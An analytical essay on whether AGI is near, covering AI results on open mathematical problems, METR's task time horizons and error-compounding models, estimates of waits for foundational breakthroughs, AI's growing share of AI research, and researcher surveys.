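Unsolved problems avoid the most obvious kind of leak, because a developer can't train a model on an answer nobody has found, unless the answer is in some forgotten paper. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the long-standing cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture is that every network that stays connected when any one link is cut has a collection of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Like the problem that Knuth reported, this suggests that a model can find an argument nobody had written down.

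But companies have little reason to publicise the problems their models failed to solve. Epoch AI counted failures as well when it gave Astra a fixed budget for each of 68 problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős that no mathematician was known to have solved. Astra solved two, or 3%. With so few problems, its true success rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 10%. This is good evidence that Astra can sometimes produce original mathematics but can't do so reliably on a limited budget.

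Mathematics also has the features that, according to the ARC-AGI-3 paper, suit current models best. It is well represented in training data, and programs can check many answers. A problem can remain open because nobody has tried the right combination of known techniques, and a model that knows thousands of techniques might find that combination even if it handles unfamiliar subjects poorly. ARC's games are unfamiliar, but their rules are simple. A model could therefore succeed at both mathematics and ARC and still be unable to solve difficult problems in a field where nobody yet knows which methods work.

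### What would settle the question

The cleanest experiment would use models that finished training before anyone designed the test, so their developers could not have prepared them for it. The test would need several new formats, from designers who hadn't looked for tasks that current models fail. Ordinary people would also have to try the same problems for the first time. Each model should run with its normal memory settings, and the testers should publish the cost.

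If models did about as well as people across most of the formats, practice at a particular format could not explain their success. If they did poorly at first and improved only after developers had seen the formats, training for the test would be the better explanation. Witness resembles this experiment, but one researcher assembled it, and most of its detailed results are not public. ARC Prize is considering whether its next test should measure open-ended innovation. The scores of models released before that test will be more informative than those of models released six months after it.

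## Whether models can be relied on over long tasks

A model that can solve a new puzzle may still be unable to finish a week's work, because a long task gives it many more chances to make a mistake. LeCun thinks no language model can avoid this problem, based on one line of arithmetic.

### How errors compound

Suppose each token a language model writes has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones, errors are independent, and the model can never recover from one. The probability that an n-token answer is correct is then (1 − e)^n. *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, a Japanese page of notes, reproduces posts in which LeCun adds that training can make e smaller but cannot eliminate the problem.

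If the error rate per step, e, is 0.001, the chance of success is 90% over 100 steps, 37% over 1,000, and about one in 22,000 over 10,000. To have an even chance of success over 10,000 steps, a model could make an error only about once every 14,000 steps.

The algebra is correct, but the assumptions may not describe real systems. Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls a 2024 interview in which LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption and the interviewer, Lex Fridman, asked whether the process might correct itself. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, makes a similar point about models paired with a program that checks their output. A programmer also makes frequent mistakes, but tests catch many of them and she fixes those before anyone else sees the code.

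Suppose a model still makes an error at one step in 1,000, but notices and repairs 99% of its errors. Only one step in 100,000 then leaves lasting damage, and the chance of success over 10,000 steps rises to 90%. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the chance is 37%. Lasting errors would still ruin a long enough task, as LeCun says, but the same is true of people, who still manage to finish long projects. One error can also lead to others, for example when a model builds on a false assumption it made an hour earlier. Researchers therefore have to measure how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

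### How METR measures a time horizon

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed measuring a model by its 50% time horizon. This is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. Models usually finish several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model works for two hours.

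METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and uses the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the task's length. If three successful attempts took one, two and four hours, the task length would be two hours. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that METR relies on an expert's estimate instead for 29% of its 228 tasks.

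The model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits this curve to the results:

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h × (1/4)^(1/β). If β is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. A smaller β makes the curve shallower and the 80% horizon shorter.

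### From GPT-4 to Claude Mythos Preview

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
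| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | At least 16 hours | Beyond the range of the tasks |

The first four rows come from a January update by METR (2026). METR later corrected a fitting mistake that had raised recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Even so, horizons grew more than a hundredfold in three years, which is strong evidence against the idea that compounding errors would soon stop progress on long tasks of this kind.

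METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it fails half the time, so measuring it requires tasks that the model often fails, and few of METR's tasks are hard enough for the strongest models. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, none takes longer than 30 hours, and people have completed and timed only five of the 31. With so few long tasks, a handful can change the result. When METR left out the tasks it had published, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to 7 h 11 min, mostly because the model had done very well on a few of them. The shortage of long tasks also explains the wide interval that Lee (2026) reports for Opus 4.6 in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

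Equal multiples on this scale may not represent equal progress, either. Nguyen and Fithian find that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for models as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. They don't dispute the exponential growth.

METR addressed the shortage of long tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes an article in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as much longer and in some cases more open-ended. Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models did worse where the work needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff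 considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The original time horizons largely did not reflect these weaknesses because METR chose tasks that a program could score.

### The half-life of an AI agent

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) used the shape of METR's curves to study how agents, AI systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves, fail. He proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. On this model, an agent's success rate has a half-life. An agent that completes half of all tasks that take a human one day would complete a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to get through both days' worth of work without failing.

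If the failure rate is constant, the 80% horizon should also be about a third of the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) = 0.32), because an agent with an 80% chance of getting through one stretch of work has a 51% chance of getting through three (0.8³ = 0.512). Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered that close enough to the prediction, given the noise in the data.

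A constant failure rate fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well. On METR's older set of 170 tasks, the model's 50% horizon was 4 h 49 min, so a constant rate predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes. METR's figure was 27 minutes, or 0.09 times the 50% horizon. The table compares the constant rate with the METR curve that passes through both of Opus 4.5's horizons (β ≈ 0.58).

| Length of task | Success with a constant failure rate | Success on METR's curve |
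|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 98% | 88% |
| 27 minutes | 94% | 80% |
| 2 hours | 75% | 63% |
| 4 h 49 min | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 10% | 33% |

METR's curve shows Opus 4.5 failing surprisingly often on short tasks and succeeding surprisingly often on long ones. Longer tasks are still harder for it, but length explains less of its failures than Ord's model implies.

### Failing later or failing at different tasks

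One explanation is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers use for machines whose failure rate changes with age. The fitted failure rate fell during the task for every model, and even faster for people. An agent that understood the task well enough to get through the beginning might already have finished the hardest part. Ord accepted this result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) and gave up the assumption of a constant failure rate.

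He may have given it up too quickly, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of all tasks and one hour on the other half. On one-hour tasks, it completes 93% of the easier ones and 50% of the harder ones, for an average of 72%. On ten-hour tasks, it completes half of the easier ones and almost none of the harder ones, for an average of 25%. A single constant failure rate that gave 72% at one hour would give only 4% at ten. The failure rate is constant on every task, but it seems to fall because almost all the long tasks the agent completes are easy ones.

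Zhao (2026) proves a general version of this point in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. The failure rate could fall, stay constant or rise within each task and still produce a curve as shallow as Opus 4.5's, so METR could not tell which by measuring the curve more accurately.

In six attempts at each task that takes people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance of success on every attempt at every task, all six attempts would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks. Many of its failures therefore came from particular tasks it couldn't do, and trying again would rarely have helped. But a user who learned which tasks those were could rely on it for many of the others.

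Zhao uses repeated attempts to test whether a model's failure rate stays constant within each task. If it does, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, two successes at the shorter task were more common than one at the longer task, which suggests that failure becomes more likely as a task goes on. The newer data are less clear, and when Zhao used only tasks that people had actually timed, the result was inconclusive for all ten leading models.

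These results may mean that early mistakes damage later work, as LeCun would expect. Or they may only mean that a task that takes people twice as long is more than twice as hard for a model. Zhao concludes that METR's data isn't enough to tell which explanation is right. The analysis depends on assumptions that can't be checked with that data, but it does show that Hamilton's evidence for a falling failure rate is weaker than it looked.

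### How much depends on the fitted curve

Opus 4.5's low ratio partly results from METR's method. METR reads the 80% horizon off the same curve as the 50% horizon rather than measuring it separately. In a January note on the limits of the method, METR (2026) warned that better results on very long tasks can make the curve shallower and so lower the 80% horizon, even if the model hasn't become worse at any task.

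Failures on very easy tasks have a similar effect. The curve predicts that a strong model will complete almost every two-minute task, so a few careless failures flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by counting all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes as successes. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.10 to more than 0.22, although the results on longer tasks were unchanged.

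METR also tried giving every model the same slope, which predicted results on unseen tasks better than fitting each slope separately. Nguyen and Fithian confirmed the improvement on nearly all their measures. With a common slope, every model has the same ratio between its two horizons. After a correction for errors in task lengths, Opus 4.6's horizons are 7 h 51 min and 1 h 30 min, a ratio of 0.19. Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 therefore probably exaggerates how uneven the model was. But 0.19 is still well below 0.32, so the simple half-life model does seem to be wrong for METR's tasks taken together.

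The choice of curve matters far more at higher standards of reliability. For Opus 4.5, assuming a constant failure rate gives a 99% horizon of about four minutes, whereas METR's curve gives about seven seconds. Neither figure is very trustworthy, because measuring 99% horizons would, by METR's estimate, take about 300 very different tasks of each length, with faults in far fewer than 1% of them. Time horizons are therefore poor evidence about whether models can be left unsupervised, though they are good evidence that models can do longer tasks than before.

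### Tests closer to real work

The tasks also limit what time horizons can show. They are self-contained and come with clear instructions, and none involves working with other people. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that such artificial tasks, timed by a small and biased sample of people, reveal almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers. This goes too far, because if METR's contractors were all slow, every horizon would be too long, but the growth from minutes to hours would remain. His objection to the tasks is stronger, because METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when automatic tests scored it.

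Horizons also vary by subject. METR found in earlier work that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software tasks, partly because models were poor at interpreting images. GPT-6 Astra's results suggest that models have become much better at computer use, but GPT-6 Astra still failed more than a quarter of the tasks on a computer-use test.

Freelance work is a harder test because the result has to be acceptable to a client. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety introduced in October 2025, uses projects that freelancers had been paid to do, including animations and architectural designs. At its launch, the best agent produced acceptable work for 2.5% of the projects. That result is too old to describe current models, but models at about that time had horizons of several hours on METR's tasks.

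METR has also compared agents with people on an open-ended project, in which volunteers have spent two years finding ways to train a small language model faster. METR estimated that each further 1% of speed costs about $2,500 of human labour, and it gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to continue the volunteers' work. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 improved training speed by about 1% and 1.5%. Agents were better value than people only on budgets below about $3,300 at most, and the weaker models were not worth using at all. The estimate of human labour costs is very uncertain and the project is unusual, but the result fits METR's broader finding that agents do small jobs cheaply and lose that advantage on larger ones.

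The evidence closest to ordinary work comes from AI companies' records of their own use of models. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses OpenAI and Google data to argue that the tasks models can manage in real research are much shorter than METR's chart suggests. He adds that the length of tasks that models could handle inside OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of the chart implied.

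This is an important reason not to apply METR's numbers directly to jobs. It is weaker evidence that models are improving slowly, because employees choose which tasks to give the models. If employees hand over vaguer and harder work as models get better, the success rate for tasks of a given length can stay the same while ability rises. METR avoids this problem by giving every model the same tasks.

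### The cost of checking

In 2023, Sutskever told Patel that if AI models proved economically disappointing, the reason would be unreliability. He said that having to double-check every answer would greatly reduce the models' value. He compared them to self-driving cars, which seemed able to do everything long before they were reliable enough.

Unreliability matters more when the work is harder to check. Suppose a task takes a person four hours, a model completes it correctly 80% of the time, and she can check the result in one hour. Redoing the failures adds an average of 0.8 hours, so she spends 1.8 hours on the task instead of four. Even at a 50% success rate, she spends only three. But if checking takes 3.5 hours, as it might for a legal opinion that depends on dozens of documents, she spends an average of 4.3 hours with the 80% model and would be better off doing the task herself.

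Models can be very useful for programming, where tests catch many errors with little effort, and much less useful for equally long tasks in other fields. An AGI that people could trust with most jobs would need to be right nearly always, or at least detect when it might be wrong and ask for help. People rely on colleagues who make mistakes partly because those colleagues usually notice when they might be wrong and ask for help.

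### What would settle the question

To test whether errors compound, researchers need to set the same project at several lengths, as Zhao suggests. They could divide a 16-hour project into one-hour parts and have an agent attempt each part many times, starting from correct work. If the agent completed each part 95% of the time, and errors were independent and never repaired, it should complete the whole project about 44% of the time. A much higher rate would show that the agent repairs its earlier mistakes, and a much lower rate would show that its mistakes lead to others. Researchers could also insert errors deliberately and count how many the agent finds.

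The trial that would show whether notes can replace built-in memory, with an agent and a person doing the same job for several months, could also show whether the agent is reliable enough for that job. The employer would have to include the job's vague requests and changes of plan, and record how many hours other people spend checking and correcting the agent's work and the person's. If the agent needed no more help than the person across many kinds of jobs, unreliability would no longer be a good reason to doubt that AGI is near. If it did well only in jobs where a program can check the work, the time horizons would have measured progress in those jobs and not in work generally.

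## Whether needing a breakthrough means a long wait

Even if trials like these showed that existing methods will never produce AGI, it might not be far off, because the wait would depend on how long foundational advances take to arrive. Sutskever thinks current methods will fall short, yet he told Patel that a machine might learn as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. Sarma and colleagues describe a similar spread among researchers who expect AGI to need more than scaling, with some placing it in the 2030s and others in the 2050s or later.

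### Predicting the wait from the time already passed

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander asks how large an advance AGI would need. The last advance as large as the transformer came nine years earlier, and the last as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, came sixteen years earlier. He then uses the time already passed as a guide to the remaining wait, applying Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that the longer something has lasted, the longer it will probably go on.

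The mathematics treats today as a random moment between the last advance and the next. If t years have passed and w years remain, the fraction of the interval that has passed is t/(t + w). For a random moment, this fraction is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The remaining wait is longer than s years exactly when the fraction is below t/(t + s), so:

P(wait longer than s) = t/(t + s)

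The advance has a 25% chance of arriving within s years when the chance of a longer wait, t/(t + s), is 75%. Solving for s gives s = t/3, which is three years for an advance like the transformer and a little over five for one like deep learning.

| Size of advance | Years since the last one | 25% chance within | 50% chance within | 75% chance within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 9 | 3 years | 9 years | 27 years |
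| Deep learning | 16 | 5.3 years | 16 years | 48 years |

Alexander remarks that three to five years is about as long as people who believe in LLMs alone expect AGI to take. But his formula gives only a 25% chance of a breakthrough in that time, whereas their figure is when they actually expect AGI. The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance as big as the transformer, or more than 48 for one as big as deep learning. His argument works against anyone who thinks a missing advance puts AGI safely in the distant future, but it doesn't show that needing one makes no difference to the date.

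The formula also uses very little of the history of AI. Alexander's list of landmarks dates the multi-layer perceptron, an early layered network, to 1967. In 2009, the formula would have given another landmark only a 2% chance of arriving within a year, and deep learning arrived in 2010. In 2018, it would have given a 50% chance of another advance like the transformer within a year, and there arguably still hasn't been one. The formula is meant to work on average, so two misses don't refute it, but they are a good reason not to rely on it heavily.

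Alexander thinks the rule probably overestimates the wait, because the number of AI researchers has grown so quickly. Although researchers make the easy discoveries first, he argues that growing fields add enough people to keep the time between advances roughly constant. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that fits both points. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors, steady progress has required more and more research effort. The paper also collects estimates that staff at leading AI companies grew by a factor of two to three each year from 2023 to 2025. Companies cannot keep hiring at that rate for long, so advances may slow down unless AI can do the work of the additional researchers.

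### Which advances to count

The starting date depends on which past advances count as breakthroughs. Alexander's list also includes the chain-of-thought methods of 2024. If those were as important as the transformer, only two years have passed since the last breakthrough, and the formula gives a 25% chance of another within eight months. If they only improved existing methods, which seems more accurate, the nine-year figure stands. Alexander's list omits mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* names them alongside the transformer as a rare "eureka" moment.

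The next large advance might also not be the one that AGI requires. The transformer changed the whole field but did not let networks keep learning without forgetting, and another advance of that size could make models far cheaper without solving that problem. Alexander's formula estimates the wait for any advance as large as the transformer. That wait can be much shorter than the wait for the particular advance that AGI requires.

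### If AGI needs several advances

The wait could be much longer if AGI needs several advances and each one depends on the one before. As an illustration, suppose that foundational advances arrive at a constant average rate of one every eight years. That figure falls between the seven years that separate deep learning from the transformer on Alexander's list and the nine years since the transformer. With a constant rate, the time already passed doesn't affect the expected remaining wait, unlike in Alexander's formula.

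The average number of advances in five years is 5/8, or 0.625. The chance of none is e^(−0.625), or 53.5%. The chance of exactly one is 0.625 times that, or 33.5%, and the chance of exactly two is 10.5%. Subtracting these in turn from 100% gives the first column of the table.

| Advances needed | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 46% | 71% | 92% |
| Two | 13% | 36% | 71% |
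| Three | 3% | 13% | 46% |

Someone who expects AGI to need one advance can therefore regard it as quite likely within ten years, while someone who assumes the same rate of advances but expects AGI to need three should regard it as unlikely. If only half of all advances were of the right kind, the chance of getting the one AGI needs within five years would fall from 46% to 27%.

The wait also depends on whether the advances must come one after another. If different groups could look for them at the same time, and each search succeeded at the same average rate of once every eight years, the chance of having them all within five years would be 22% for two advances and 10% for three. Some candidates seem independent. For example, a group working on continual learning doesn't have to wait for another group to finish a better world model.

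Nobody knows how many advances AGI needs. It probably doesn't need a separate one for each weakness of current models, so the four steps in Marcus's plan don't necessarily imply a long sequence. Marcus listed ten limits of deep learning in 2018, and training larger networks on more varied text reduced several of them at once. A better way of learning might similarly fix both poor sample efficiency and forgetting, if they have a common cause.

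AGI might not need any further breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues report a fairly broad consensus that today's approach, which leaves a model's weights frozen after training, is insufficient for AGI. But they expect researchers to add missing abilities, such as continual learning and nearly unlimited context, through "evolutions" of current methods. They distinguish these from "paradigm shifts" such as completely new architectures, which they consider almost impossible to predict. Many people who say that AGI needs something new may mean only an evolution, and large research groups are already working on those.

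### From discovery to use

Even after someone finds the right idea, turning it into a useful system may take years. The transformer dates from 2017, but its first great commercial success, ChatGPT, came in 2022. Alexander argues that this delay won't recur, because companies spent most of those five years building up their compute. If someone made an advance in 2030, a leading company could train a very large model with it almost at once.

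Reasoning models support his view, since they matched gold medallists in the International Mathematical Olympiad within a year of OpenAI releasing its first one. But companies could add reasoning to language models they already had, whereas a new architecture might require them to start again. Some advances might not suit existing data centres. Genewein and colleagues mention analog computing and neuromorphic chips, which imitate neurons more closely, as possible parts of a shift. Building enough chips of a new kind would take years.

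People can also be slow to recognise an important idea. On Alexander's list, 43 years separate the multi-layer perceptron from modern deep learning. The missing idea may already be in a paper that few people have read. If so, the wait depends on when somebody tries it at the right scale.

Alexander thinks companies would find a breakthrough quickly if they needed one. In his view, they have no reason to risk a new approach while LLMs still improve with scale. If that improvement stopped, he thinks they would spend a few months trying existing proposals, and progress would then resume at its old rate. Genewein and colleagues also expect radical changes mainly when current methods plateau.

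Companies will probably search harder if scaling fails, but the available proposals still may not work. Safe Superintelligence, AMI Labs and others are already pursuing alternatives, but have not yet shown a public result that matches the best language models. "A few months" is therefore a guess, and the field has gone much longer without a landmark of this kind, from 1967 to 2010.

### Whether current systems could invent their successors

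All these calculations assume that people make the advances at roughly the historical rate. If AI doubled that rate, the table's ten-year column would apply to five years, and the chance of getting two advances within five years would rise from 13% to 36%.

Sarma and colleagues raise a strong objection to this hope. Current architectures may be unable to reach AGI or to invent the architectures that could, because inventing them requires creative leaps that today's systems cannot reliably make. People would then have to find the new ideas themselves, no matter how much code AI wrote for them.

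A designer doesn't need an ability to build a machine that has it, so the objection needs more support than the fact that current models lack the missing ability. Engineers who are slow at arithmetic can design a fast calculator, and a model that forgets everything when its context window is cleared might still write down a learning rule that prevents forgetting. Models have also found some original arguments in mathematics, so the claim that they can never produce a new idea seems too strong. The more serious version of the objection concerns judgement about which questions to ask, which results to trust and when to persist with an idea that looks bad at first.

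### What AI companies report about their own research

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day a person worked. Researchers were also running more experiments than ever, although they had much more compute.

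High-level planning remained a very small share of what the agents wrote. People still set priorities and decided which ideas to pursue. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed someone to intervene at least once.

Eleven days later, Anthropic published its own index, using Epoch AI's scale from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude had reached that level in 26% of the company's AI research and development by August. The share rose over about half a year, from less than 1% in February according to Mint, or from 1% in March according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*.

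Level 5 would require the AI to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, develop and test a solution, and put that solution into use without a person. Anthropic said none of the work it measured had reached this level.

Both companies measured their own systems by their own methods, so these figures deserve some caution. OpenAI, for example, used an AI classifier to decide whether tasks had succeeded. Even if every figure is accurate, the two reports mostly show how much of the work AI does, so Anthropic's 26% could rise to 90% while people still supplied every important idea.

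### Engineering speed and new ideas

AI has become very good at research tasks with a fixed goal and an automatic score. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 achieved an average speed-up of about 3x, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview achieved about 52x. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a 4x speed-up.

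In a more open-ended trial, Anthropic had agents study how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one. A score of 0% meant doing no better than the weak supervisor, and 100% meant matching a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of compute. The result is impressive, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

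Anthropic also tested research judgement by collecting 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. The increase suggests that judgement can improve with newer models. The 64% doesn't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had made a poor choice.

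Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, ran a trial that comes closer to testing whether agents can develop new ideas. They obtained the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model no longer resemble its training data. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional compute for experiments to answer each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers from 1 to 6.

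Both papers failed clearly, with scores of 2 and 1. The agents did the engineering well: they surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one software bug. Their initial hypotheses resembled those of the original researchers. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial data sets and abandoned the ambitious ones within about ten hours. One agent had planned to explore three methods for up to 48 hours and stopped after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

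AI reviewers also warned the agents about many of the faults that the human experts later found, and the agents' own reviewing system never recommended acceptance. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of reconsidering their approach. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if AI can recognise good research better than it can produce it, reinforcement learning could use AI reviews to train better research agents. They couldn't check how accurate the reviewers were, because the reviewers had no good papers to accept.

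Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, produced much the same failures. Stronger models have appeared since, so the trial doesn't measure what AI can do now, but it revealed a weakness that would be especially damaging in a search for foundational advances. Neural networks looked unpromising for decades, and a researcher who dropped every idea after one poor result on a small data set would have dropped them.

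Anthropic replies to this kind of worry by pointing out that great ideas are rare and most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. AI can therefore speed up progress a great deal even if it never acquires good research judgement. This argument is strong if incremental progress is enough to reach AGI, but if AGI needs a foundational advance, faster incremental work helps only by letting people test their ideas sooner.

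How much AI shortens the wait for a breakthrough depends on how researchers spend that time. Suppose an advance would take six years of building and testing and two years of working out what to try. If AI made the building and testing ten times faster, the wait would fall from eight years to 2.6. If building and testing took only two of the eight years, the same speedup would cut the wait only to 6.2 years. Testing also requires compute, not just code. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs only 10%.

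### Whether progress could feed on itself

AI could shorten the wait far more if each improvement in AI made the next one easier to find. Cunningham and colleagues work out when AI progress would keep accelerating with no growth in the number of researchers or chips. In their model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. The basic condition for acceleration is:

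a + b × c > 1

- a is the percentage change in the speed of algorithmic improvement when algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving out AI's help. Studies of past research generally put it below 1, because further improvements get harder to find.
- b is the percentage by which algorithmic improvement speeds up when AI becomes 1% more capable.
- c is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms become 1% more efficient.

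If a were 0.4, for example, b × c would have to exceed 0.6. Below the threshold, AI still speeds up research, but the effect fades as improvements get harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues tentatively estimate that AI progress could sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15% more productive. From engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At the recent pace of 14 points a year, 9% per point would make research about 3.3 times as productive after a year, while 15% would make it about seven times as productive. The feedback is therefore considerable but still below the threshold. They think it has been getting stronger and do not rule out that it will cross the threshold soon.

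AI could speed up AI research without necessarily producing new ideas. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with improvements that are easy to check, such as making a model run faster, and less with new architectures. The result could be a "growth spurt" that ends when the easy improvements run out. For example, if the low-level programs that run a model already use a chip at 50% efficiency, perfecting them can at most double their speed. Progress would then depend again on the parts of research that AI had not accelerated.

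New architectures are expensive to check because a design may work in a small network but fail in a large one, or show its advantages only in a large one. Genewein and colleagues think self-improvement might stall for a similar reason, if evaluation methods can't keep up with new systems. But some designs are easier to judge. If a small model could learn a hundred tasks in sequence without forgetting the first, researchers would notice at once, even if they didn't know whether the method worked at full size.

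### What would count as a foundational advance made by AI

An advance made by AI should meet the same standard as one made by people. A 52-fold speed-up of existing training code doesn't meet it, however useful. A learning rule that let a large model improve at a job for months without losing other skills probably would. Independent researchers would need to reproduce the result in large models and rule out extra compute as the explanation.

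The AI would also have to supply the central idea. If a person asks for a network that uses only attention to process all the words in a sentence at once, and the AI writes the code, the person has made the advance. If the person asks only for a better way to translate sentences and the AI proposes that design, the AI deserves most of the credit. Telling these cases apart would usually require full records of the prompts and experiments. Level 5 on Anthropic's scale is a poor substitute for this test, because a system could fix routine faults with complete autonomy and never have an important idea, while a level 4 system could have one under a person's supervision.

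Researchers could test the ability by training a model only on material from before the transformer's publication in June 2017. They could give it the translation systems of that year and ask it to improve on them with a realistic amount of compute. Attention was already one component of those systems, so the model would have to discover that a network could rely on it almost entirely. The researchers would have to avoid guiding the model towards an answer they already know. They would also have to count the failed runs, since a good design that appeared once in 10,000 attempts would be of little use unless the model could pick it out.

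## How likely researchers and forecasters think near-term AGI is

In a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The association surveyed 475 people, about two-thirds of them academics, according to The Decoder. Critics of scaling quote the 76% figure more often than any other survey result.

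The question was about a method and gave no date. Someone who expected a breakthrough within three years and someone who expected none this century could both have answered "very unlikely". The result is therefore good evidence that most respondents doubted scaling in early 2025, when the best models had a time horizon of about an hour, but very little evidence about when they expected AGI.

In a smaller online survey in October 2026, the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers when they expected AGI and whether current methods could achieve it. It defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years.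 Yet 52.4% thought it required a fundamental breakthrough, and only 19.4% were sure that current methods were enough.

Of the 103 people, 68 thought AGI existed or was at most five years away, and 54 thought it needed a breakthrough. At least 19 therefore gave both answers, perhaps because they expect the breakthrough soon or because they answered inconsistently. Even a random sample of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

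### The AI Impacts surveys

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has been asking researchers when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", which it defines as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. This definition includes physical tasks, so it is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. The dates below come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, and the numbers of respondents come from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

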